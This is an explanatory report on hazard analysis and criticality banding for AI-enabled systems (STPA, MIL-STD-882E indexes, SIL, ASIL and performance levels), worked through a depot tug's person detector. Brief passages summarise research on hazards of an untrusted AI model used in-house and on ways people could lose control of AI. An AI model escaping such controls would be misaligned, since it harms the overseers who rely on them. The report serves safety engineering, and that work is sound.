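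Other scenarios come from the process model. In one, everyone on the supervisor's screen has had a box round them for months, so the supervisor has stopped looking for people without one. The detector misses the kneeling loader and draws no box, and the supervisor overlooks the loader too. In another, the supervisor correctly stops the tug, but the loader then ducks below the camera's view to reach a coupling. The supervisor sees an empty path and restarts the tug.

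The team turns each scenario into a constraint on the design:

- While people are nearby, a supervisor watches one tug, and the tug travels at no more than 1.5 m/s.
- The depot regularly tests supervisors with recorded video in which some people have no box.
- After a stop, the tug stays still until a laser scanner confirms that the space ahead is empty, whatever the supervisor commands.

None of these changes the detector. A team that had analysed only the detector's failures would have had little reason to write them.

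### Data sets and models as parts of the diagram

STPA was developed for systems such as aircraft, so people who apply it to AI have had to decide where a data set or a trained model goes in the diagram. Rismani and colleagues did this for three systems and turned the results into a guideline, PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). The systems were the sepsis warning, which uses linear regression; an insulin-dosing algorithm for an artificial pancreas, which uses reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from a score); and the text-to-image tools that some artists use for storyboards. They drew three diagrams for each system, covering different stages of its development and use.

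The sepsis data set is a controlled process, and the data collection team, the data processing team and the hospital's database manager act on it. In the image tools, the model and the filters that screen prompts and pictures are also controlled processes. In the artificial pancreas, however, the learning agent and the pump are controllers because they set the dose without a person.

An advisory component can also become a controller. The sepsis warning is nominally advice, and the clinician decides. But if the hospital requires physicians to use it, the warning constrains their decisions, and Rismani and colleagues treat it as a controller. The same applies to the advisory tug. If the depot tells drivers to brake at every warning, they are in practice carrying out the detector's commands, even if the design documents describe it as advisory.

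PHASE also broadens what counts as a loss. The lists for the three systems include loss of time, patient privacy and creativity as well as loss of life. Rismani and colleagues add a loss scenario that they consider particular to AI, in which retraining, an update or wider use changes what the system does faster than anyone adjusts the safeguards. A more familiar scenario is missing feedback between teams. Developers often train a model on data that another group collected earlier, and have no way to report problems back to that group. For example, the tug's developers might know that their detector misses kneeling people while the photographers keep taking pictures of people standing up.

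General-purpose tools caused trouble at the first step, setting the boundary. "Use of the demo" was too vague for anyone to tell whether a hazard inside it was controllable. The boundary was instead drawn around making and publishing a particular storyboard, where somebody chooses the prompt, sets the filters and decides to publish.

The lead author carried out all three PHASE analyses and checked the hazards against the literature and with experts. The sepsis analysis drew on one preliminary meeting and a published paper, the insulin analysis on monthly meetings with two researchers over eight months, and the image analysis on eight interviews and a 15-person workshop. Students on a graduate course in responsible AI then tried the guideline, and their feedback helped refine its wording. This is decent evidence that someone who knows the method can complete it for very different systems.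 It doesn't show that PHASE finds more than another technique would, because the three cases had no other analysis to compare with. Rismani and colleagues also concede that the result depends on the analyst, who is free to leave the social parts out of the diagram, and they suggest that several analysts work separately and compare lists.

### When there are no inner commands to draw

Reinforcement learning is harder to analyse because the trained agent turns sensor readings straight into actions, so an analyst can't draw separate boxes for seeing, planning and steering. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) instead divide the mission into phases in *RL-STPA*, a project with US Army funding. They test the trained agent on each phase, add disturbances such as wind and sensor noise, and use the failures to change its training.

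Their example is a simulated drone delivering a package in a forest. In the obstacle-avoidance phase, the four unsafe control actions are failing to avoid a tree, avoiding one that isn't there, reacting too late, and reacting too weakly. They then flew the drone past a single tree in different winds.

| Wind | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
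| 18 m/s | 40% |

With three trees and no wind, the rate was 90%. The researchers traced most of the failures to the drone avoiding trees too strongly or too weakly, and added windy conditions to its training. They did not report how the retrained drone performed.

The tests found a serious weakness, but Senczyszyn and colleagues draw too generous a conclusion from them. They call the agent safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, including wind of up to 4.5 m/s, yet it failed 5% of the time at that wind speed. Even in still air it came closer to the tree than the 0.25 m minimum, which is the first hazard on their list. The still-air figure also rests on only 20 flights, and 20 successes in a row are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of nearly 14%. A team working on the tug could use this method to look for weak spots, but not to decide that the system is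 safe to deploy.

### Whole organisations in the diagram

An STPA diagram can cover much more than the machine. Crombie and Byrne (2023), in *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance*, analysed a language-processing system at their employer, the Aerospace Corporation, which works on American space programmes. Managers there write weekly reports. One model picks out paragraphs with a negative tone, and another flags similar ones across customers, so a person can check whether several programmes share a risk.

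They drew 13 control structures and found 69 loss scenarios that involve unsafe commands. Another 86 scenarios involve either sound commands that are carried out badly or problems in the controlled process itself. From these scenarios they derived more than 100 mitigations. The totals partly reflect the template, since 39 of the scenarios come from applying the same three causes to each of the 13 structures. The groups listed under the 69 unsafe-command scenarios add up to 83, perhaps because some scenarios belong to more than one group.

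One of the hazards is that managers may leave bad news out of their reports. In the diagram, the chief engineer's office is the controller, its guidance to managers is the command, and the number and source of negative items are the feedback. No test of the language models would reveal this problem, because a model can't identify a risk that nobody wrote down. Many of the mitigations are also organisational, such as peer reviews and a maintenance plan. Those specific to AI include choosing suitable training data and monitoring the input.

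Crombie and Byrne also began an analysis of a conceptual system that looks for faint objects in infrared images. They judged STPA effective at finding problems before the architecture was fixed, which is when a PHA takes place.

Two papers from 2025 apply STPA to the most capable general-purpose models. Mylius points out that the companies building them describe workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts in their safety frameworks, but no systematic way of identifying hazards. His worked example is a hypothetical AI company that does its own research with a model it doesn't trust. The causes of hazards he finds range from a software bug to commercial pressure that delays a shutdown. He doesn't claim that only STPA could have found them.

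Barrett and colleagues offer prompts for each part of a control loop to help analysts find ways people could lose control of an AI. The prompts cover one simple loop during operation, but they don't yet fully cover systems with several AI agents, systems that modify themselves, or controllers that are part human and part AI. The last gap is a problem for the supervised tug, because a person and a computer share the job of stopping.

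### A robot that holds patients

Stefanakos and colleagues recorded which technique led to each requirement for the breast X-ray robot from the previous section. They used SHARD's guidewords for technical and procedural deviations, and STPA only for actions by the radiographer and the patient.

Analysing the radiographer and the patient separately was useful because their unsafe actions call for different remedies. The radiographer may accept the patient's posture before it has settled, or approve a planned movement without checking its safety margins. The patient may move before the arms have returned to a safe position, or fail to say that something hurts. Remedies could include a clearer display for the radiographer and an easy way for the patient to interrupt. The team also listed seven errors that can happen at any stage, including misreading status indicators and trusting the automation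 too much.

The most crowded stages were determining the patient's posture and positioning the arms. One resulting requirement keeps the X-ray locked until the posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient agrees and the radiographer confirms. Counting the attributions in the paper's two tables of requirements gives this picture:

| Requirements | SHARD alone | STPA alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
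| Existing ones that the team tightened | 10 | 4 | 5 |
| New ones | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 7 | 7 |

About a quarter of the 27 requirements came only from STPA, and nearly half came only from guidewords. A team that had stopped after either analysis would therefore have missed several requirements that it later thought necessary. The difference in counts doesn't show that SHARD is the better method, because it was applied to a larger share of the system.

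### Which technique finds more?

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran the best test of this question, a controlled experiment with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, randomly assigned to three groups of seven. The experiment compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA on the software controllers for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. The students worked on paper, so that no technique would benefit from better software.

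Abdulkhaleq and Wagner measured effectiveness by the number of different software safety requirements, and STPA was more effective by that measure. It also took longer, contrary to their hypothesis that it would be more efficient as well as more effective. That a result went against their hypothesis makes the study rather more believable. They found no significant difference in how easy the techniques were to understand or use.

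The tug's team can draw only limited conclusions from this experiment. The participants had little or no experience of the techniques, and an expert with ten years of FMEA experience might do much better, or might miss the same things in less time. The experiment counted requirements for software, where STPA's supporters say the older techniques are weakest. It did not include HAZOP, and none of the three systems had a learned component.

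Abdulkhaleq and Wagner summarise an earlier study in which Leveson and colleagues compared STPA with the civil aviation process in ARP 4761, using an aircraft wheel brake as the example. The ARP 4761 process includes functional hazard analysis, fault trees and FMEA. STPA identified hazards that this process had omitted, particularly in software, human factors and operations. Leveson invented STPA, so she is not the ideal person to judge it, but the kinds of hazard she reports are those one would expect from the method's logic.

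*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares STPA with DeepSTPA, an extended version whose diagrams also cover the development process and the details of how the learned component works. STPA found only some of the hazards that DeepSTPA found, which the paper calls unsurprising because an analyst who draws more control actions will find more unsafe ones. DeepSTPA was also more complex and took more time.

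The length of a hazard list depends heavily on what the analysts include in their diagram of the system. A HAZOP with a node for the supervisor would also have produced a longer list.

Together, the studies suggest that STPA tends to produce more requirements about software and people than FMEA and fault trees do, but takes beginners more time. None of them establishes whether STPA is better than a HAZOP of the same scope.

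None of these studies counts accidents either. One team might list forty hazards for the tug, most of them variations on a confusing screen, and leave out the kneeling loader. Another might list twelve and include him. The studies' measures would score the first list higher, even though only the second could help prevent his death.

The nearest thing to evidence about outcomes is a pilot at Google, which Mylius cites in answer to the complaint that STPA is too laborious. Two engineers working part-time for five months identified defects in an online service. Finding those defects early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. If that is right, the effort was small for the benefit. But the judgement was made in hindsight and concerns reliability, not injuries. One of the pilot report's two authors also co-wrote the STPA handbook, and no second team spent the same time using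 FMEA for comparison.

### Getting a ranking out of STPA

A PHA has to end in a ranking, but the four steps don't produce one. The analyst assumes the worst case, so the analysis includes an unsafe control action whether it might happen daily or once a century. A project manager faced with 155 scenarios, as in the Aerospace Corporation's study, will reasonably want to know which ten to deal with first.

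STPA's defenders reply that the team can add the ranking afterwards. Each unsafe control action is linked to a hazard and each hazard to a loss, so the team can rank the actions by the severity of the losses they could lead to. Mylius suggests using these links to focus on the worst hazards from the third step onwards. Stefanakos and colleagues rated their findings on four levels, from "High" down to "Annoyance".

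Charnetzki and Pomales (2025), in *Hazard Analysis for RAG-LLM Systems*, go further. Working for the US Department of Defense, they used STPA to study language models that look up documents before answering. They warn that long hazard lists quickly become overwhelming and repetitive, and they reduced theirs to six scenarios. AI specialists rate how likely the technology is to cause each one, and users rate the damage to their work. For a fictional business-analysis tool, the ratings were:

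| Scenario | Technical risk | Severity for the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Poor output goes undetected | High | High |
| User can't correct poor output | Low | High |
| Malicious user obtains malicious content | High | Moderate |
| User relies on the system too much or too little | Moderate | Moderate |
| User engages in unauthorised use | Low | Moderate |
| Harmless prompt produces unacceptable content | Low | Low |

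This answers the objection as far as procedure goes. The ratings are still expert judgements, as they are in most early hazard analyses, and STPA does not make them more accurate.

Severity alone also does little to separate the tug's entries. Three of the four unsafe stop commands lead to H1 and a possible death, so all three are Catastrophic. To rank them, the team needs to know how often each would happen, which it could estimate by staging encounters and timing the supervisors. It also needs to know what else could stop the tug. A late command from the supervisor matters much less if a laser scanner can cut the drive independently, and the control diagram already shows whether such a device exists. Several schemes for assigning criticality bands depend on this information.

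## Banding by control authority and severity

MIL-STD-882E assigns each software function a criticality band, which it calls the software criticality index. The band depends on the severity of the mishap the function could cause and on its control authority, meaning how far the software can cause or prevent that mishap before a person or another device steps in. The index runs from 1, which requires the most safety work, to 5, which requires none.

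### Why software gets no probability

Elsewhere in the standard, risk combines severity with probability, but for software the Department of Defense replaces probability with control authority. It argues that the chance of a single software function failing is hard to determine and can't be estimated from past data, because most software is written for one application. A valve maker can estimate a failure rate by counting failures among ten thousand identical valves, but there is no comparable set of separately written brake controllers for the same tug.

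The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) is the working guide to the scheme. It says that analysts need not assign a probability to a software cause, but that they should still consider in the PHA how that cause affects the likelihood of the mishap.

The argument fits a learned detector less well, because a team can measure its miss rate. But a rate that holds only for familiar images would be an unreliable basis for a band. Using control authority also means that a developer can lower the tug's band only by making the outcome less severe or giving the software less authority, not by improving a test score.

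### The five control categories

Smith (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, traced the standard's software section to a 2008 NATO publication on munitions software and the 2010 American *Joint SW Systems Safety Engineering Handbook*, which has the same category definitions. Categories 2 and 3 each have one definition for software that issues commands and another for software that informs a person.

| Control category | Software that issues commands | Software that informs a person |
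|---|---|---|
| 1: Autonomous | Controls hardware, with no possibility of planned detection and intervention to prevent the mishap | (none) |
| 2: Semi-autonomous | Controls hardware, but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to detect the danger and intervene | Displays information on which the operator must act at once; a fault or delay lets the mishap happen |
| 3: Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that another "control entity" must complete; redundant, independent safeguards cover each defined hazardous condition | Supplies information for critical decisions; several redundant, independent safeguards cover each hazardous condition |
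| 4: Influential | (none) | Supplies information that the operator uses, but avoiding a mishap doesn't require the operator to act |
| 5: No safety impact | Controls nothing that matters to safety | Supplies nothing that matters to safety |

The matrix in the 2012 edition combines these categories with the severity categories from the hazard log.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
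|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2: Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3: Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4: Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5: No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The software criticality matrix looks like the risk matrix, but the Department of Defense warns that it does not assess risk. An index of 1 means that the team has to do the most work before relying on the software, not that the software is likely to kill someone.

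The first column matters most for the tug. Categories 1 and 2 both give an index of 1 when the outcome could be a death, so a safeguard that moves the software from category 1 to category 2 doesn't change the band. If the worst outcome were Critical, the same safeguard would change the index from 1 to 2, which is less critical.

### What each index demands

The index sets the minimum level of rigour. It also sets the risk level that the team must record if it leaves the tasks required for that level of rigour unfinished.

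| Index | Analysis | Testing | Risk recorded if tasks are incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth, safety-specific | High |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth, safety-specific | Serious |
| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth, safety-specific | Medium |
| 4 | None specified | Safety-specific | Low |
| 5 | None | None | Not a safety matter |

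The last column lists a project's options when it can't or won't do the work. For index 1, the program manager either pays for the missing tasks or prepares a formal case for accepting a High risk. The users' representative must agree before the responsible authority accepts a High or Serious risk. If the team completes the tasks, it uses the results to reassess the original hazard's risk, as Smith's process outline explains.

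Under the joint guide, analysts assign the index during the functional hazard analysis (FHA). For each function, they consider what would happen if it were unavailable, malfunctioned, ran out of sequence or ran at the wrong time. The function takes the worst severity they find. For "report people ahead", missing a person could lead to a death and reporting someone who isn't there could lead to lost working days, so the function is Catastrophic.

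The Joint Services Software Safety Authorities specify that this severity is "unmitigated", so analysts can't lower it to account for a safeguard. They can credit the safeguard only through the control category.

Their guide also expands the standard's short task list into a detailed table. Many tasks are the same whatever the index. Every program does a PHA and an FHA, and tracing safety requirements to hazards applies at indexes 1 to 4. Reviewing the safety requirements for correctness and completeness starts at index 3. Programs may tailor the table if the buyer approves, but the guide advises them to change only which levels need a task, not the task's wording.

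### Banding the four tugs

All four versions of the tug belong in the Catastrophic column. Slowing the tug to 1.5 m/s makes a collision easier to avoid, but a tractor pulling a loaded trailer can still crush someone at that speed. The versions therefore differ in their control category.

The unattended tug without a scanner is category 1. If the detector misses a loader, nothing else can detect the loader and stop the tug in time, so the index is 1.

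The **supervisory tug** seems to fit category 2 only when the remote supervisor has enough time to intervene. With the 2.8-second response worked out earlier, the supervisor can save someone standing still but not someone walking towards the tug at full speed, and for that person the tug is effectively category 1. The standard's notes on category 2 also assume that the system detects its own fault and alerts whoever must act, but a detector that has missed a person registers no fault and so sends no alert. The choice of category does not change the index, which is 1 in both.

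The **approval tug** is category 2 and its index is 1, because the driver is at best a supervisor during the move. The driver does accept each move before it starts, which resembles a control entity completing the command, as in category 3. But category 3 also requires redundant, independent safeguards for each defined hazardous condition, and the driver's approval does not protect a person who walks out from behind a trailer after the tug has started.

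The category for the **advisory tug** depends on how the driver uses the warning. If the depot tells drivers to brake when the sounder goes off, and they come to rely on it, a detector that fails to warn them lets the collision happen, so the tug is in category 2 with an index of 1. If the driver watches the path and would avoid the same people with the detector switched off, category 4 fits better, and the index is 3.

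Even that lower band is open to challenge. Category 4 covers "safety-related" information, and the standard elsewhere defines safety-related as having Marginal or Negligible consequences. On a strict reading, no function that could contribute to a death can be category 4, yet the matrix gives an index for that combination. The team should agree on an interpretation with the buyer before building a test programme around index 3.

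Suppose the unattended tug gets a laser scanner wired so that the wheels turn only while both the driving computer and the scanner allow it. This arrangement can qualify for category 3 because the scanner doesn't use the camera or the detector, and the standard doesn't restrict "control entity" to people. Category 3 would change the detector's index from 1 to 2, which is less critical. To claim category 3, the team has to show that the safeguards cover every hazardous condition it has defined, including the kneeling loader and the person who steps out at close range. If the scanner's beam passes over the kneeling loader's head, the scanner only partly mitigates the hazard, and the detector stays in category 2 with an index of 1.

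| Version of the tug | Control category | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory; driver keeps watch and doesn't rely on the warning | 4 (open to challenge) | 3 |
| Advisory; driver relies on the warning | 2 | 1 |
| Approval | 2 | 1 |
| Supervisory | 2, or 1 when time is too short | 1 |
| Unattended, no scanner | 1 | 1 |
| Unattended, with independent safeguards for every defined condition | 3 | 2 |

The last row may surprise a depot manager, because an unsupervised tug with good independent safeguards gets a lower band than a supervised one without them. Whether the standard gives people too little credit is a separate dispute.

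The scanner needs a band too. Under the standard, an item that mitigates a potentially Catastrophic hazard is itself safety-critical, so the scanner's software may have to meet index 1 or 2. But if its program contains only written rules, engineers can read the code and test it against those rules.

### The Navy's delivery robots

None of these steps depended on the detector being a neural network. This agrees with one finding in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021), a paper from two US Navy warfare centres. Overall, however, Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude that hazard analysis of learned functions has to differ from traditional hazard analysis because of what comes after banding. The Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity funded the work because it was looking for ways to assess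 AI in weapon systems.

The scheme's test case is a fictional system whose design is based on real naval research. A mission planner chooses robots and routes, and two pickup trucks carry two robots part of the way. The robots then walk to a single recipient and must hand over their packages at the same moment. They follow satellite-navigation waypoints until they are close, when a separate switch transfers control to a neural network. The network recognises the recipient's side profile in colour and infrared images and steers the robot the rest of the way.

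The packages are hazardous, so giving one to the wrong person is a Catastrophic mishap. This could happen because a passer-by resembles the recipient, or because one robot is late and the recipient, who won't wait, has been replaced by somebody else when the second package arrives. The network's training images are largely synthetic, including the rain and buildings in the background. The team counted package theft, normally a security matter, as a safety issue so that they could study how the network avoids thieves.

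The team found no gaps in the existing FHA method when they used it to identify which of these functions mattered to safety. They assigned severity, control category and index as they would for ordinary software. Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude that whether a function is learned makes no difference at this stage.

The next step differs by using a two-point test to pick out functions that need extra scrutiny. A function scores one point if its developers built it from approximations, such as simulated data, instead of an equation that accurately describes the physics. It scores another if they built it from a sample of a larger population. Any function that scores at least one point is an "AI type".

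For the tug, a program that calculates stopping distance from v²/2a scores 0. A detector trained on photographs of some depot workers scores 1, because the photographs leave out many people who might enter the yard. Adding synthetic images of kneeling people raises the detector's score to 2, even though the images may make it safer. The score therefore indicates dependence on data and shouldn't be used to measure danger.

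The test also covers some software that few people would call AI. A table of brake pressures fitted to trial runs on a few surfaces would score at least 1, although an engineer can read every number in it. Nagy and Sivapragasam would probably accept this, since they treat a fitted straight line as the simplest kind of machine learning. But the test is therefore only a rough guide to which functions engineers will struggle to inspect.

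For each AI-type function, they add three columns to the FHA table. The entries below are for the tug.

| Added column | What the analyst records | Possible entry for the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Which algorithm? | The score and the algorithm; for a deep network, whether there is enough training data and whether the team considered older methods | Score 2; neural network; few images of kneeling people |
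| Is learning needed? | Whether ordinary code could do the job, perhaps for part of the population | Staff could wear radio tags that ordinary code detects; visitors might have none |
| Must it be autonomous? | Whether a person or conventional technology could check it; if not, its weaknesses, expected success rate and data sources | No; a laser scanner could have to agree before the tug moves |

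The second column is the most useful of the three because it can lead developers to remove the learned component. Nagy and Sivapragasam want developers to explain why they chose machine learning, because ordinary code is enough if they already know every input and its correct output.

The paper also adds questions to the subsystem hazard analysis. Some concern whether training prepared the algorithm for damaged messages or database entries, and whether anyone can obtain realistic examples of the damage. Others concern how the training data are assembled, because a model trained on one tidy combined source may receive data from several separate sources in use. The worked example is a simple classifier in the mission planner, which sorts 17 attributes into five classes, with 15,000 training samples.

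The team had finished the design analysis of the learned functions but was still building them when the paper was published. The exercise shows that analysts can fill in the tables for a varied system, but not that the extra columns would have prevented a package from reaching the wrong person.

### Code analysis without readable code

The difficulty begins at index 1, which requires the team to analyse the code. In ordinary software, one demanding form of this work is modified condition/decision coverage, which requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose the tug's brake program contains the rule "brake if the tug is moving and a person is ahead". Three tests are enough for this rule, one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false.

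A neural network has few decisions of this kind. The tug's detector multiplies pixel values by stored weights and adds the results, running much the same instructions whether the yard is empty or a man is kneeling in it. Whether it detects him depends on the weights, which contain no conditions to test, so a handful of pictures could exercise almost every line of the program without revealing that it misses him.

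Testing every possible input isn't a realistic substitute. Nagy and Sivapragasam say it is possible in theory for some designs, but takes too long even for small ones. A black-and-white image of 8 by 8 pixels has 2⁶⁴ possible versions. Testing them all at a million a second would take more than 500,000 years, and the tug's camera produces far larger images in colour.

They conclude that a team probably could not complete the index 1 tasks for a learned function. They advise designers to reduce either the severity of the mishap or the software's authority until better analysis techniques exist. For a potentially fatal function that controls hardware or supplies safety-critical information, they think category 3 is the lowest level of authority a team can reach. That changes the index from 1 to 2, at which the standard no longer calls for code analysis. This view is stricter than the one that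 put the advisory tug in category 4.

A real move to category 3 adds a safeguard that works when the detector fails, so a person the detector misses is less likely to die. The team understands the detector no better than before, but safety depends less on it. If the team only changed the label, it would be fair to criticise them for choosing easier requirements because the detector couldn't meet the stricter ones.

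The advice is weaker where Index 2 still requires an analysis of the software's design, because it isn't clear what that means for a trained network. The paper lists as an open question what architecture, design or code analysis can mean when even the developer has limited understanding of how the network works. A team can usefully review the network's layers, training procedure and data, but that review won't show which kneeling people the detector will miss. If the buyer decides that the review doesn't amount to design analysis, the standard requires the team to record a Serious risk.

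In the slides for *Functional Hazard Analysis (FHA) and Subsystem Hazard Analysis (SSHA)*, Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021) compare a learned function to a trained person, who needs the right training and should succeed "most of the time". This modest expectation may be realistic, but it is a good reason to want the second safeguard for a tug among pedestrians.

### The revision of the standard

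The US defence department has been considering how to update MIL-STD-882E since September 2021, when its standards executive approved the charter of a joint working group. The group could recommend revising the standard, replacing parts of it, or cancelling it in favour of a non-government one. In September 2023, the department issued Change 1 to meet commitments on reducing harm to civilians. A technical team had found 62 gaps in the standard by October 2024, when DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported on the group's progress in *MIL-STD-882E*.

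At that point, MIL-STD-882F still depended on the working group recommending a revision and the Defense Standardization Council approving it. The Air Force would then prepare the new edition in increments. GlobalSpec, a commercial catalogue of standards, lists the Air Force's Change 1 as the active and most current edition, though the listing is undated.

AI is to be considered for 882F, according to Mutuel (2024) in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a briefing from the Army's Aviation and Missile Command. Her office had begun revising its own software safety regulation and planned to adapt parts of it for AI, including the criteria for control authority and level of rigour. This goes further than the Navy paper, which did not change the control categories.

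Mutuel expected the Army to receive AI systems whose decisions a person can override, but not yet systems that nobody can override. Systems that a person can override resemble the supervisory tug. Under the 2012 matrix, any of their functions that could kill someone would usually have an index of 1 unless it had independent redundancy, so the Army can't treat code analysis as a distant problem.

Guidance on what to do instead has started to appear, mainly through training. In *Workforce Development*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) described an introductory course at the Defense Acquisition University that draws on separate guidance about machine learning and level of rigour. It has lessons on a criticality index for AI functions and on recognising evidence that a team has completed the AI rigour tasks. The slides don't list those tasks or explain how the index differs from the one in the standard.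 An advanced course was in development. Devoid and Middendorf call for a specialised safety process for AI components in *System Safety Process for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Uncrewed Systems*, but whether such components also need their own band is disputed.

These plans date from 2024 and don't show which AI tasks, if any, became official in 2025 or 2026. The standard allows tailoring, so for now a tug team that works from the published matrix can propose checks suited to the detector, such as an audit of the training images and staged encounters with kneeling workers, and ask the buyer to approve them as part of the level of rigour. If the buyer refuses and the index is 1, the team has to redesign the tug or ask someone to accept a High risk.

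## Banding by integrity level

Engineers at a depot that buys its tug from a commercial supplier may never see a software criticality index. They are more likely to work with integrity levels, the bands used in functional safety, which is the branch of safety engineering that deals with control and protection systems. They estimate the risk without a protective function and decide how much risk they can accept. The function has to remove the difference, and its integrity level measures the size of that difference.

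A level therefore applies to a function in a particular setting, not to a component. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) gives the example of a humanoid robot whose arm moves unexpectedly. The severity is low in a supervised factory cell, high in a rehabilitation clinic, and critical in the home of someone with dementia who may not react to a warning. The tug's detector would also matter much less on a fenced route than in an open yard.

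Like the defence index, an integrity level depends on severity. Its other factors are how often people are exposed to the danger and whether anyone could still avert the harm, rather than control authority.

### Failure targets in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 is the general functional-safety standard for electronic systems, and ISO 26262 adapts it for road vehicles. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a numerical target that takes one of two forms, depending on how often the function has to act.

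| SIL | Needed at most once a year: chance of failing when needed | Needed more often, or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Suppose the tug's main brakes fail once in ten years, and the depot will accept an unbraked tug only once in 5,000 years. An emergency brake has to make that event 500 times rarer, so it may fail no more than once in every 500 times it is needed, which puts it in SIL 2.

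The tug has to stop for people many times a shift, so the right-hand column applies to this function instead. Even SIL 2 then requires less than one dangerous failure per million hours of non-stop running, which is about 114 years.

These targets work best for hardware that wears out or breaks at random. For software design errors, such as one that makes a detector always miss kneeling people, IEC 61508 mainly prescribes stricter development methods at higher integrity levels.

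### Severity, exposure and controllability

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazardous event on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries), exposure from E0 (incredible) to E4 (high probability), and controllability from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). Together, the three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the most demanding. Events below A are rated QM (quality management), which means the developer's ordinary quality process is enough.

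At the highest severity and exposure, the table reads:

| | C1 (easy to control) | C2 | C3 (difficult or impossible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3, E4 | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |

In the rest of the table, the sum of the three class numbers determines the integrity level, as *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) sets out. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A.

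The tug can kill someone and works among people all day, so it scores S3 and E4. For an advisory tug whose driver keeps watch, C1 is plausible, and a missing warning is rated ASIL B. If the driver relies on the warning, C1 is no longer plausible and the ASIL rises.

These ratings are only an analogy, since the tug isn't a road car. Carmakers also have published guidance that a depot lacks. The German car industry's association has published a catalogue of driving situations with exposure classes, according to *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020). SAE International's *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2018) offers a method and example results, but only for passenger cars of up to 3.5 tonnes. A team rating a tractor with a loaded trailer has to produce and defend its own figures.

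### What happens when the driver leaves

A driver who can usually prevent the collision lowers the integrity level from D to B. Once the driver has gone, nobody in the vehicle can prevent it. *On the Application of ISO 26262* concludes that the controllability rating will generally rise to C3 at automation level 3 and above, level 3 being the first at which the driver stops watching the road. The machine may be no more likely to fail than before, but its failures now harm people whom a driver would have saved.

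Controllability may depend on people other than the driver. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) defines it by the driver's reactions alone. *Deriving a representative variant*, which cites the relevant clause and annex of the 2018 edition, also includes other road users nearby who could avoid the accident. Under this broader definition, the team could argue for C2 when a loader sees the unattended tug coming from 15 m away, because he has five seconds to step aside. It could not argue this for a loader kneeling with his back to the tug, so the hazard as a whole is still ASIL D.

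Shinde and colleagues, half of whom work for the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, propose two other measures to fill the gap. "Predictability" is how well people nearby can anticipate the vehicle's movements. "Transferability" is the vehicle's ability to hand over to a backup and reach a safe state in time, in classes from T0 (seamless) to T3 (no workable backup). Anyone claiming a class must give the conditions, the time limit, the sample size and a cautious estimate of the success rate.

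They also compare the class the designers claimed with the class the tests support. Suppose the tug's designers claim T1 for the laser scanner that cuts the drive, but its beam passes over kneeling loaders in the coupling bay, so tests there support only T3. The gap is 3 − 1 = 2, and the claim is invalid for the coupling bay unless the team changes the design or keeps the tug out.

That comparison would be useful in any scheme. Using transferability to lower the ASIL is harder to defend, because engineers are supposed to rate the hazard without the vehicle's internal safety mechanisms, which include the backup. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* similarly explains that controllability refers to the driver, not the vehicle's electronics. Lowering the ASIL this way would also count the backup twice, because ISO 26262 already has a way to credit it.

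*Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (Mohan, 2018) recommends ASIL decomposition when a complex component can't meet the rigour of a high level. Engineers split one requirement into two redundant ones and assign them to sufficiently independent parts, each able to meet the original requirement alone. An ASIL D requirement can become B and B, C and A, or D and QM.

On the tug, the last split would assign all of ASIL D to the laser scanner and leave the detector at QM. The tug would still be an ASIL D vehicle, but its learned component would need no integrity level. This is very attractive to a developer who doesn't know how to build an ASIL D neural network, so an assessor should check carefully whether the scanner can meet the safety requirement alone. If it can't detect the kneeling loader, the split isn't valid for that hazard.

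### The machinery risk graph

A yard tug that never leaves the depot looks more like a machine than a car. The machinery standard ISO 13849-1 has its own bands, called performance levels, from a to e (the most demanding). Engineers find the required level with a short decision tree called a risk graph. They decide whether the injury would be slight or serious, whether people are exposed seldom or often, and whether a person in danger could avoid the harm.

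| Injury | Exposure | Avoidance possible | Avoidance scarcely possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Seldom | a | b |
| Slight | Often | b | c |
| Serious or fatal | Seldom | c | d |
| Serious or fatal | Often | d | e |

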